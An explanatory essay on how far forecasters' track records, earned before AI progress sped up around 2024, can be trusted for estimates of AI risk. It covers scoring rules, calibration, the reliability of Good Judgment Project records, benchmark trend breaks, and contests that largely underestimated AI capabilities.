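# Judging forecasters of AI risk when their track records come from a different regime

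## What is a forecasting record, and what is a change of regime?

An estimate of AI risk is a forecast in which a named person or a panel gives the probability that AI will cause some serious harm by some date. Almost none of these forecasts have reached their dates, so people deciding whose estimate to believe look at what else the forecasters got right, such as elections, recessions or the progress of AI itself. This is reasonable as long as the conditions under which the forecasters succeeded still apply, but AI has changed so fast since about 2024 that those conditions may not hold.

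Nardo (2026) set out the worry in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, a short post on the forum LessWrong in December. ("Alpha" is a trader's word for an edge over the market.) Nardo wrote that some people have excellent records on AI, but that they built them while the outcome depended mainly on technical progress. They extended straight lines on logarithmic graphs even when the result sounded like science fiction, and the trends continued. What happens with AI now depends increasingly on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture. Those graphs won't show whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, or whom voters will blame for lost jobs. Nardo supports this argument with a claim-by-claim check of earlier scenarios. Testing it requires some method, starting with how to score a forecaster.

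### Scoring a forecaster

A track record is a person's scored predictions on questions that have since resolved. A typical question has a yes-or-no answer and a rule for settling it. One example in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), posed on 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics settled it with a release on 13 August.

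Forecasters are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)² over all questions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not scores 0.04 and 0.09, for an average of 0.065. If the first event had not happened, that forecast would have scored 0.64. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing about the questions.

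The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The 80% forecast gets a penalty of 0.22 if the event occurs and 1.61 if it does not. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice makes little difference for ordinary questions but a large one for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster occurs after one person gave it a probability of 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier penalties are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9.

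Both rules reward honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the forecaster believes q and states p, the expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

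which is smallest when p = q. (Charging the plain gap between p and o would not work. Anyone who believed 60% would then do best by saying 100%.)

The leftover term, q(1 − q), affects comparisons between people. If the belief is right, this term is the uncertainty of the question itself, which honesty cannot reduce. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance. So a person who gives a 5% chance to each of many such rare events will score about 0.05 without knowing which will happen, while a person with real insight into close elections might score 0.15. Ranking the two by raw score would wrongly put the first person ahead.

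Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their raw Brier scores by picking easy ones. Researchers correct for this by comparing forecasters on the same questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the spread. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) does the same across 398 resolved questions. Metaculus has a "peer score", which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between a forecaster's probability and the geometric mean of everyone else's. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens, when the others' mean was 60%, earns about 29 points.

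All such adjustments require forecasters to have answered some of the same questions, or to be linked through others who did. A generalist who forecast ceasefires and an engineer who forecast benchmark results may have no questions in common. The questions are also an unrepresentative sample of events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that forecasting platforms lean towards topics that competitive forecasters find interesting.

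Calibration is a separate property: the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Of all the events to which someone gives 70%, about 70% should occur. A good Brier score does not guarantee this. Take a forecaster who faces many evenly balanced questions, says either 95% or 5% to each, and picks the right side 85% of the time. The Brier score is 0.138, far better than 0.25, yet the "5%" events happen 15% of the time. Stating 85% and 15% instead would have improved the score only to 0.128. In a league table the overconfidence barely registers. For someone deciding what precautions a 5% risk justifies, it is a threefold error. (Calibration alone is no proof of skill either, since a person who always states the long-run average is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything about the case at hand.)

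Superforecasters and domain experts recur in studies of AI forecasts. Superforecasters are generalists whom tournament organisers selected for top accuracy, mostly on short-run geopolitical and economic questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes them as the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events. Studies recruit domain experts, such as machine-learning researchers or economists, for their knowledge of a subject. Many have never had a forecast scored, so the case for listening to them rests on that knowledge.

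### Three ways for a regime to end

A regime is a period in which the same causes drive outcomes in roughly the same way, so past patterns remain a guide. Economists call the point where one regime changes to another a structural break, which is a lasting change in how outcomes come about rather than a run of surprises. A regime can end because the rate of change shifts, new causes appear, or different questions start to matter, and each of these weakens a forecasting record as evidence in a different way.

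When only the rate changes, the same causes keep operating, but faster or slower. Suppose the length of task that AI can handle has been doubling every seven months and starts to double every four. A forecaster who extrapolates the old trend expects the length to grow about 11-fold over two years, but it grows 64-fold. Once the change is visible, the forecaster can correct the error simply by measuring the growth rate again.

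Forecasters are harder to judge when the new regime introduces a new cause. Suppose a government ignores AI for a decade and then begins to restrict it. Its attitude hardly varied during that decade, so the old data contain almost no information about the effect of a change, and forecasters could ignore politics without lowering their scores. We therefore can't tell from their scores whether they understand politics, which is the core of Nardo's complaint.

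When a question is of a new kind, a forecaster's record has no relevant entries. One of Nardo's examples is how the public will respond to "warning shots", accidents that are alarming enough to change minds but not catastrophic. Even if a forecaster has correctly predicted many test scores and training budgets, we need other evidence to judge whether that skill carries over to predicting public reactions.

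### The regimes of AI since 2020

From about 2020 the main pattern in AI was scaling. Laboratories trained language models with more computing power on more data, and performance rose along fairly smooth curves, so people who forecast by extending straight trend lines did well. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scores 119 points and GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.

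In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has since climbed by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. This appears to be a new rate with a known cause and date.

The date of the change is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) locates a break in April 2024, after which the slope is 1.95 times steeper, and Epoch AI finds a break in the same month on its own index. But on the "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR, Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024 and puts it at only 40%. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes half the time. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*,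 fits two joined lines to the time-horizon data and refits them many times with some of the points left out. Ninety per cent of the resulting break dates fall between the start of 2023 and May 2024. That whole range precedes the release of o1-preview, so if it is right, the release of reasoning models cannot have started the faster trend. Commenters suggested that laboratories had begun reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards a model for answers a computer can verify, some time before that release.

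There was also doubt about whether the faster trend would last. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) treats reasoning as a one-time boost with its own S-shaped course and projects a plateau in the near future. Later evidence has gone against that projection. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, but in October Todd concluded that progress had stayed on the faster trend throughout.

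Forecasters have to decide whether a regime has ended while the data still fit both answers, and in both accounts this ambiguity lasted a long time. Todd's forecasts in early 2025 often fell between the old trend and the new one. In January 2026, some 21 months after the April 2024 date, Cotra, who works at METR, was still unsure and raised a year-end forecast of the time horizon only from just under 20 hours to 24.

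A trend can break on one measure and stay smooth on another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later data. The index, the time horizon and a mathematics composite all sped up. On WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories had not trained for that setting, or that the year of earlier data was too short to reveal a break. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may be narrower than it looks. For research taste, meaning judgment about experiments, *TasteVal* (2026) places the break much later, at GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

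The choice of scale alone can produce the same effect. In the kind of model that Epoch AI used for its mathematics composite, the chance of a correct answer follows an S-curve in the gap between the system's ability and the question's difficulty. If that gap rises in equal steps from −3 to −1 to 1 to 3, the chance of a correct answer rises from 5% to 27% to 73% to 95%. Progress that forms a straight line on a plot of ability therefore shows a slow start, a surge and a levelling off when plotted as test scores.

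The spread of agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, has no precise date. It matters because once firms use AI for real work, the outcome depends on customers, employers, regulators and voters as well as on engineers. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Nardo dates the political awakening to mid-2026.

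### When AI speeds up AI research

The newest candidate for a change of regime is AI's contribution to AI research. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

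Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index are growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust.

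The baseline for METR's doubling begins almost exactly at the 2024 break that Epoch AI identifies, so the doubling comes on top of an earlier near-doubling. Together, the two would make the pace more than three times that of 2022 and 2023. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different indices and Anthropic is one company.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives reasons to think that the cause of progress has changed as well as its rate. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. On simple assumptions, labour must rise by roughly the square of the speed-up, which Cotra puts at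 4 to 9 times, and by perhaps 10 times once the easier ideas run out. Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report about 12. AI supplies the extra labour, and better AI supplies more of it. This feedback loop can keep changing the rate of progress, so a forecaster who coped with the change in 2024 by measuring the rate again could still fall behind.

People outside AI companies may also be late to notice a change of regime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone would be consistent with a single jump and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Most forecasting questions resolve based on public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant capabilities are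 also getting harder to measure.

### Capabilities, effects and catastrophe

Forecasts about AI are of three kinds. Capability forecasts concern what systems can do, such as how they score on a test or how long a task they can complete. Forecasts of social effects concern things like revenue, employment, laws and public opinion. Catastrophe forecasts concern mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

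Only forecasts of AI's capabilities and effects have been scored in large numbers. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but by September it had reached 94%. For effects, Todd compared most forecasters' expectation that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 with the actual figure of 5.7%. Estimates of catastrophe cannot be checked this way. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts about extinction, but only its nearer-term questions have been scored.

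Waiting a year does little to show which forecaster is better. If one person gives a 1% chance of catastrophe in the coming year and another gives 10%, and no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores on that question are 0.0001 and 0.01, where lower is better. One ordinary question about a by-election could easily change their average scores by more than that.

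## How well does forecasting skill last when conditions are stable?

To judge how much less a track record tells us after a change of regime, we need to know how well it predicts later accuracy when the regime stays the same. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that collected and scored over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers between 2011 and 2015. World politics was not calm in those years, but the task changed little. Each year similar people answered similar questions, with deadlines usually less than a year away. This is about the best case for relying on a track record, because the record is used under the same conditions in which it was earned.

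### The Good Judgment Project

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes four annual forecasting tournaments in which IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete. IARPA wanted better ways to draw forecasts from crowds. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won by a wide margin every year. Its volunteers forecast more than 500 events, including pandemics, changes of leader, negotiations and economic shifts. One question from September 2011 was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

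According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), IARPA chose questions whose sensible answers lay between 10% and 90%, and most resolved between a month and a year later. The tournaments therefore tested almost nobody on events with a 1% chance or events decades away.

The project also ran experiments on its own volunteers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the first year, when the team randomly assigned people to one of nine conditions. Some received training in probabilistic reasoning, some learned to build scenarios and some had no training. Within each of these groups, some people worked alone, some could also see what others believed, though they still worked alone, and some joined teams of about fifteen. Random assignment let the researchers separate the effects of training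 and teamwork from differences in talent, and they found that both training and teamwork helped.

Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. At the end of it, the project named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). It ranked most people by Brier score, and those who traded in its prediction markets by their earnings. The superforecasters worked together in elite teams the following year. The organisers chose the 2% cutoff themselves, and a forum discussion, *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, includes the objection that nothing in the data suggests a natural gap between superforecasters and everyone else.

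IARPA's version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors on every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2, and a yes-or-no forecast scores twice what it would on the scale used so far. On this scale, giving even odds to every answer in the second year would have scored 0.53. The best superforecaster that year, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14. Kokotajlo calculates that someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, roughly the middle of the field. Someone who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time scores about 0.13.

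### How far the superforecasters kept their lead

Forecasters who finish at the top of a large field have probably been lucky as well as good. The luck won't repeat, so their scores should fall back towards the average the next year, an effect called regression to the mean. The further they fall, the more luck contributed to their original scores. If accuracy were all luck, one year's superforecasters would be ordinary forecasters the next.

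The 2015 paper *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters as a group did not regress to the mean in either of two consecutive years and stayed accurate across hundreds of questions. Kokotajlo, who draws partly on Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, reports some regression among individuals, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65.

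A correlation of 0.65 means that people keep about 65% of their lead over the average, if the spread of scores stays the same. On a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The next year we would expect them to average about 1.6 above it, which is still very good. But we would expect only about a quarter of them to make the top 2% again, far fewer than the 70% who actually did.

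The elite teams probably explain much of the difference. The project put its best forecasters on these teams just as it began measuring whether their skill would last. Even teams of ordinary volunteers were 23% more accurate on average than people working alone, and superforecasters had stronger teammates to learn from. They also shared information, so their scores would tend to rise and fall together. The absence of regression is therefore good evidence of how well skill lasts when an organisation selects talented forecasters and supports them. For someone who keeps forecasting alone, 0.65 is the safer figure, although Kokotajlo suspects that it understates skill because unpaid volunteers have children, change jobs and stop following the news.

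### Why a few dozen questions separate forecasters poorly

Suppose that every event in a set of independent questions has a true chance of 70%. Ann says 70% each time and Bob says 60%. Ann is the better forecaster, but her expected Brier score is only slightly better than his, at 0.21 against 0.22 on the ordinary 0-to-1 scale. Bob scores better than Ann on each event that doesn't happen, so he can lead if slightly fewer events happen than expected. He leads 27% of the time after 30 questions and about 12% of the time after 100.

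Reliability measures this problem for a whole group. It is the share of the differences in forecasters' scores that reflects lasting skill and not luck, and it runs from 0 to 1. If luck on different questions is independent, then reliability after n questions is

R = n / (n + k),

where k is the number of questions at which skill and luck contribute equally to the differences. The more alike the forecasters are in skill, the larger k becomes. To estimate reliability, researchers can split each person's record in two and correlate the halves. If skill stays constant, that correlation is the reliability of a record half as long.

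Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) compared the two halves of each forecaster's record in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, using data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA's follow-up tournament. The 2018 season had 188 questions, and the 326 volunteers in the main sample answered 14 each on average. The halves of their records correlated at only 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the scoring method. The 2019 season had 398 questions and 547 paid workers, who answered 55 each on average, and the correlation rose to between 0.54 and 0.66. Longer records should produce a higher correlation, but the paid workers also took part more regularly than the volunteers.

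If we treat half of a 2019 record as about 27 questions, k is about 23 with simple scoring and 14 with the most elaborate method. With these values, the formula gives a rough guide to records of other lengths.

| Questions answered | Reliability, simple scoring | Reliability, elaborate scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 27 (observed) | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
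| 200 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Among people like these, a record of ten questions reflects luck more than skill. Someone known for a handful of correct calls about AI has a record of about that length, and it is often weaker evidence than the count suggests. If all ten calls depended on whether one trend continued, they are closer to one success than to ten. The effective sample size, or the number of independent questions that would carry as much information, may be two or three.

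The table also suggests that luck alone doesn't explain why the year-to-year correlation in the Good Judgment Project was only 0.65. A season had over 100 questions, and among people who answered all of them, luck alone should have left a correlation above 0.8. Some of the shortfall must come from people who answered only some of the questions. The rest could come from changes in skill or effort between years, which would mean that track records become slightly less informative over time even when the world doesn't change. The comparison is loose because the two tournaments recruited different people.

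Collecting long forecasting records takes a lot of work. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, which compares small elite crowds with larger ordinary ones, notes that finding elite forecasters takes thousands of participants and hundreds of questions over several years. Few people who publish estimates of AI risk have been through a similar selection process.

### Past accuracy, test scores and habits

Other signs of skill might substitute for a long track record. The competition's organisers tested forecasters' reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge before they began, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* compares how well these tests and past accuracy predict later accuracy. The test scores, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in 2018 and 11% in 2019.

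In both seasons, past performance became the stronger predictor once 20 questions had resolved, although the average person had answered fewer than 20. "Performance" here includes both activity and accuracy. Among the 2018 volunteers, until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their later accuracy better than their earlier accuracy did. Many of those forecasts were revisions of earlier answers.

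The clearest comparison uses questions that were not used to fit the models. In 2018, predictions based on tests and background correlated at 0.22 with people's later accuracy, and predictions based on their records correlated at up to 0.41. In 2019 the figures were 0.21 and 0.55. Adding test results to a good measure of past accuracy didn't improve the correlation in either year. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, also call past accuracy the best predictor of future accuracy. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the differences between people unexplained, partly because luck affects the later scores too.

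Education is a small example of a predictor that did not carry over to new conditions. Among the volunteers of 2018, it accounted for 44% of the differences in accuracy that tests and background could explain. Among the paid workers of 2019, it explained none of them, probably because only 11% of the workers had a degree. Past accuracy helped predict performance in both groups.

Track records have a smaller advantage when the goal is a good pooled forecast rather than identifying the best forecasters. Most of the gain came from having some sensible way to tell strong forecasters from weak ones. In 2018, the plain average of the crowd had a Brier score of 0.271 on the doubled scale. Weighting people by their test results and background improved it to 0.239, and weighting them by the best measure of past accuracy improved it to 0.238. In 2019, records helped more than tests, but the best weighting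 still only improved the score from 0.339 for the plain average to about 0.324.

In a 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues call frequent updating the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied over 400,000 of the tournament's forecasts in *Small steps to accuracy* and concluded that people who update in small increments forecast better. Small updates suit questions on which news arrives gradually, but they could leave a forecaster well behind the facts when a regime has just ended. These tournaments had no obvious way to reveal that weakness.

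### Is the skill general?

A good record in geopolitics tells us little about AI unless some of the skill is general. Item response theory offers one way to study this. Designers of school examinations use it to estimate a pupil's ability and the properties of each question at the same time. Merkle and colleagues applied it to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts in 2016, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* extends their model. In simplified form,

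accuracy of person i on question j = (easiness of j, given the time left) + λⱼθᵢ + luck.

Here θᵢ is the person's skill, and λⱼ is how sharply the question separates skilled people from unskilled ones. A question that nearly everyone answers well reveals little about anyone's skill, so it gets little weight in the model. This model is the elaborate scoring in the table above. With 80 resolved questions from 2018, it explained 57% of the differences between forecasters on the remaining questions, compared with 34% for a simple average. The gap narrowed considerably once the researchers adjusted the simple average for how early people had made their forecasts.

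The model gives each person a single θ across all subjects, and that θ predicts accuracy on later questions. This could happen whether skill is general or specific to a subject. Suppose one forecaster understands only commodity prices and another only elections. If the early and late questions contain the same mix of the two, each person will do about equally well both times, and early and late scores will correlate without any general skill. A better test is whether people who do well on one subject also do well on another. Kokotajlo reports that they did in the tournament, where the questions were fairly diverse and accuracy on some correlated highly with accuracy on others.

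The traits that go with accuracy also suggest that forecasting skill is general, since someone who is good with numbers and willing to change an opinion can apply both abilities to a new subject. In 2019, scores on a test of completing number series correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.30 and scores on a short numeracy test at 0.23 to 0.28, compared with only 0.10 or 0.11 for political knowledge. Knowledge may matter more than that, because the items on the knowledge quiz barely correlated with one another, which made it a poor measure.

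It is less certain how far these results generalize. The 2018 questions included whether the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, who would win Mexico's presidential election, and what gold would cost on a given day. The subjects differ, but forecasters can approach them in similar ways, by looking up how often such things happen, reading the news, and adjusting their estimates. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* lists as a limitation that forecasters were researching topics they mostly didn't know well, and it remains an open question whether the results hold where they have real expertise. There is separate evidence on how previously accurate forecasters did on AI questions.

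### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The best-known claim about the Good Judgment Project is that its amateurs beat professionals who had access to secrets. In the version Kokotajlo quotes, the project outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25 or 30%. People often take this to mean that superforecasters are better at forecasting than intelligence analysts.

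The comparison doesn't show a difference in individual skill, because the two groups' forecasts were pooled in different ways. The analysts traded in a market. The project used an algorithm that averaged its volunteers' forecasts, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The push corrects for the average being too close to 50%, since each person usually has only part of the available information. Mellers and colleagues' chapter reports that this algorithm beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%, so a 30% gap could arise even if the individuals were equally skilled.

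According to the quoted claim, superforecasters also beat the project's own prediction market, which was open to ordinary volunteers, by about the same margin as they beat the analysts' market. If both margins are right, the two markets were about equally accurate. That is still remarkable, because only the analysts had classified information.

Pooling probably isn't the whole explanation. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite later work suggesting that the skill of a crowd's members may matter more than how their forecasts are collected or combined, and the project had selected its best people by their scores, which employers of analysts don't normally do. The evidence supports the claim that a well-run pool of tested forecasters can outperform an internal market of specialists. It gives no reason to prefer one superforecaster's opinion to one specialist's, which is the choice that readers of AI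 risk estimates often face.

### Accuracy at longer horizons

Forecasts are less accurate the further ahead they are made. In the model from *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, average accuracy on a question is highest just before it resolves, falls quickly at first as the remaining time increases, and then levels off at a floor. Skill can offset some of this loss. Kokotajlo reports that across all four years of the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

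Nearly all of this evidence comes from short-range forecasts. Questions in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition stayed open for an average of 68 days in 2018 and 87 days in 2019. Kokotajlo concludes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years ahead.

Part of the case for that pessimism is Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, who gave probabilities for events up to five years away. In 1988, for example, they judged whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. According to Mellers and colleagues' 2015 paper, the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance. But unlike superforecasters, they had not been selected for accuracy, and some of their forecasts spanned the end of the Cold War. Their poor results might reflect the long horizon,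 the lack of selection or a change of regime, and the study can't easily separate the three. Estimates of AI catastrophe have the same problem, because a longer horizon leaves more time for a regime to end.

### Calibration in different subjects

Much larger data sets now exist for crowds than for individuals. In October 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, covering twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint with the same scope, reports that market prices across platforms and subjects become well calibrated early, while information is still scarce,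 despite systematic biases.

This is encouraging about pooled forecasts in ordinary conditions, but we can't use it to predict which forecasters' records will last. A market price combines many people's opinions, and their errors partly cancel. The price can therefore stay well calibrated from year to year even as the people trading in the market change.

The biases matter more for AI risk than the good average. EconoTimes reports that crowds systematically overestimated or underestimated what would happen in some highly consequential areas. An average over a million questions can easily hide such biases. Suppose that crowds give many events a 10% chance, that 95% of those events are in well-calibrated subjects, and that 20% of the events in the one remaining subject happen. Then 10.5% of all these events happen, and the calibration looks excellent. But someone who relied on the forecasts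 in that last subject would be preparing for half the real risk.

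## Did accurate forecasters foresee the rise in AI capabilities?

Mostly, they did not. Over the past decade, superforecasters, AI researchers and most others whose forecasts can now be checked expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The size of their errors varied, and a few errors were due more to the design of a test or a deadline than to bad judgment.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists survey rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents are domain experts, but AI Impacts did not select them for forecasting accuracy.

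In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay for a high-school class. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with events up to 2023. Six dates were too early and six too late, so the researchers showed no bias either way. The only outcome outside their 90% confidence range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

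Grace repeated the questions in summer 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents, and the answers were much worse. Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than the median date and none that came on time or late. Some had happened before the survey. The poker program Pluribus had beaten champions in 2019, but the median date for that milestone was 2027. Three months after the survey, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached five milestones that the respondents had placed between four and ten years away.

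Alexander suspects that many respondents chose dates at a comfortable distance from the present, about three years away for things that sounded easy, five to ten for medium ones and around 50 for hard ones. If everyone had answered only this way, the dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, but the median move was three years. People who answer this way look accurate whenever a milestone happens to arrive at their usual distance, as several did for the 2016 group. The 2016 answers also depended heavily on wording. The median date was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 for machines that could do so in every occupation.

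Another reason to distrust the 2016 survey's good result is that Alexander, scoring it in 2023, could only count milestones that had happened or whose predicted dates had passed. The researchers had predicted that AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, so in 2023 that forecast could not be scored. AI was proving such theorems by 2026, some forty years early. Scoring a long-range survey after a few years leaves out forecasts that are decades too slow, because they can't yet be shown to be wrong.

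*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports that researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. The 2023 respondents still put the automation of all occupations at 2116, so their forecasts continued to depend on how the question was worded.

### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

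Benchmark scores are less open to dispute than milestones. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Contestants predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The two most discussed are MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

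The contestants underestimated the best scores on MATH and MMLU at the first deadline. They predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the best scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside their 90% intervals. Their forecast for a video benchmark was more accurate, and they slightly overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering.

The MATH result also shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on the deadline. The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, which appeared on the day of the deadline. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. The contestants would have been lucky to be judged then, because they didn't expect a score above 50% until 2025. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, did not foresee the result either. In a separate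 forecast that Steinhardt paid for, the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50% in 2026.

After this, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for the following year, which held up well when *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored them. The best MATH score by June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave. Steinhardt had warned in advance that their median of 72.5% was too low, since combining two already published methods would give 74.2%.

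Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and Steinhardt's own forecasts first, then the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), then that tournament's superforecasters, with Hypermind last. The ranking is rough because it covers two benchmarks and because the XPT participants predicted scores for 2024, so Steinhardt judged them against what Metaculus expected in 2023. A participant in both contests also recalled that an early version of Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter.

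Still, the contest gives some reason to think forecasters can recover from a change in the rate of progress. Steinhardt was as surprised as anyone by the first year's scores, but he was accurate a year later after working through the possible sources of improvement one by one. People close to the AI companies, though, sometimes do well on such questions because they have already seen the answer. Steinhardt stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

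### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT is the best direct comparison of proven forecasters with specialists. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people made and discussed forecasts in four stages over four months of 2022. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

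Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily have been due to chance. Both groups far outperformed a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

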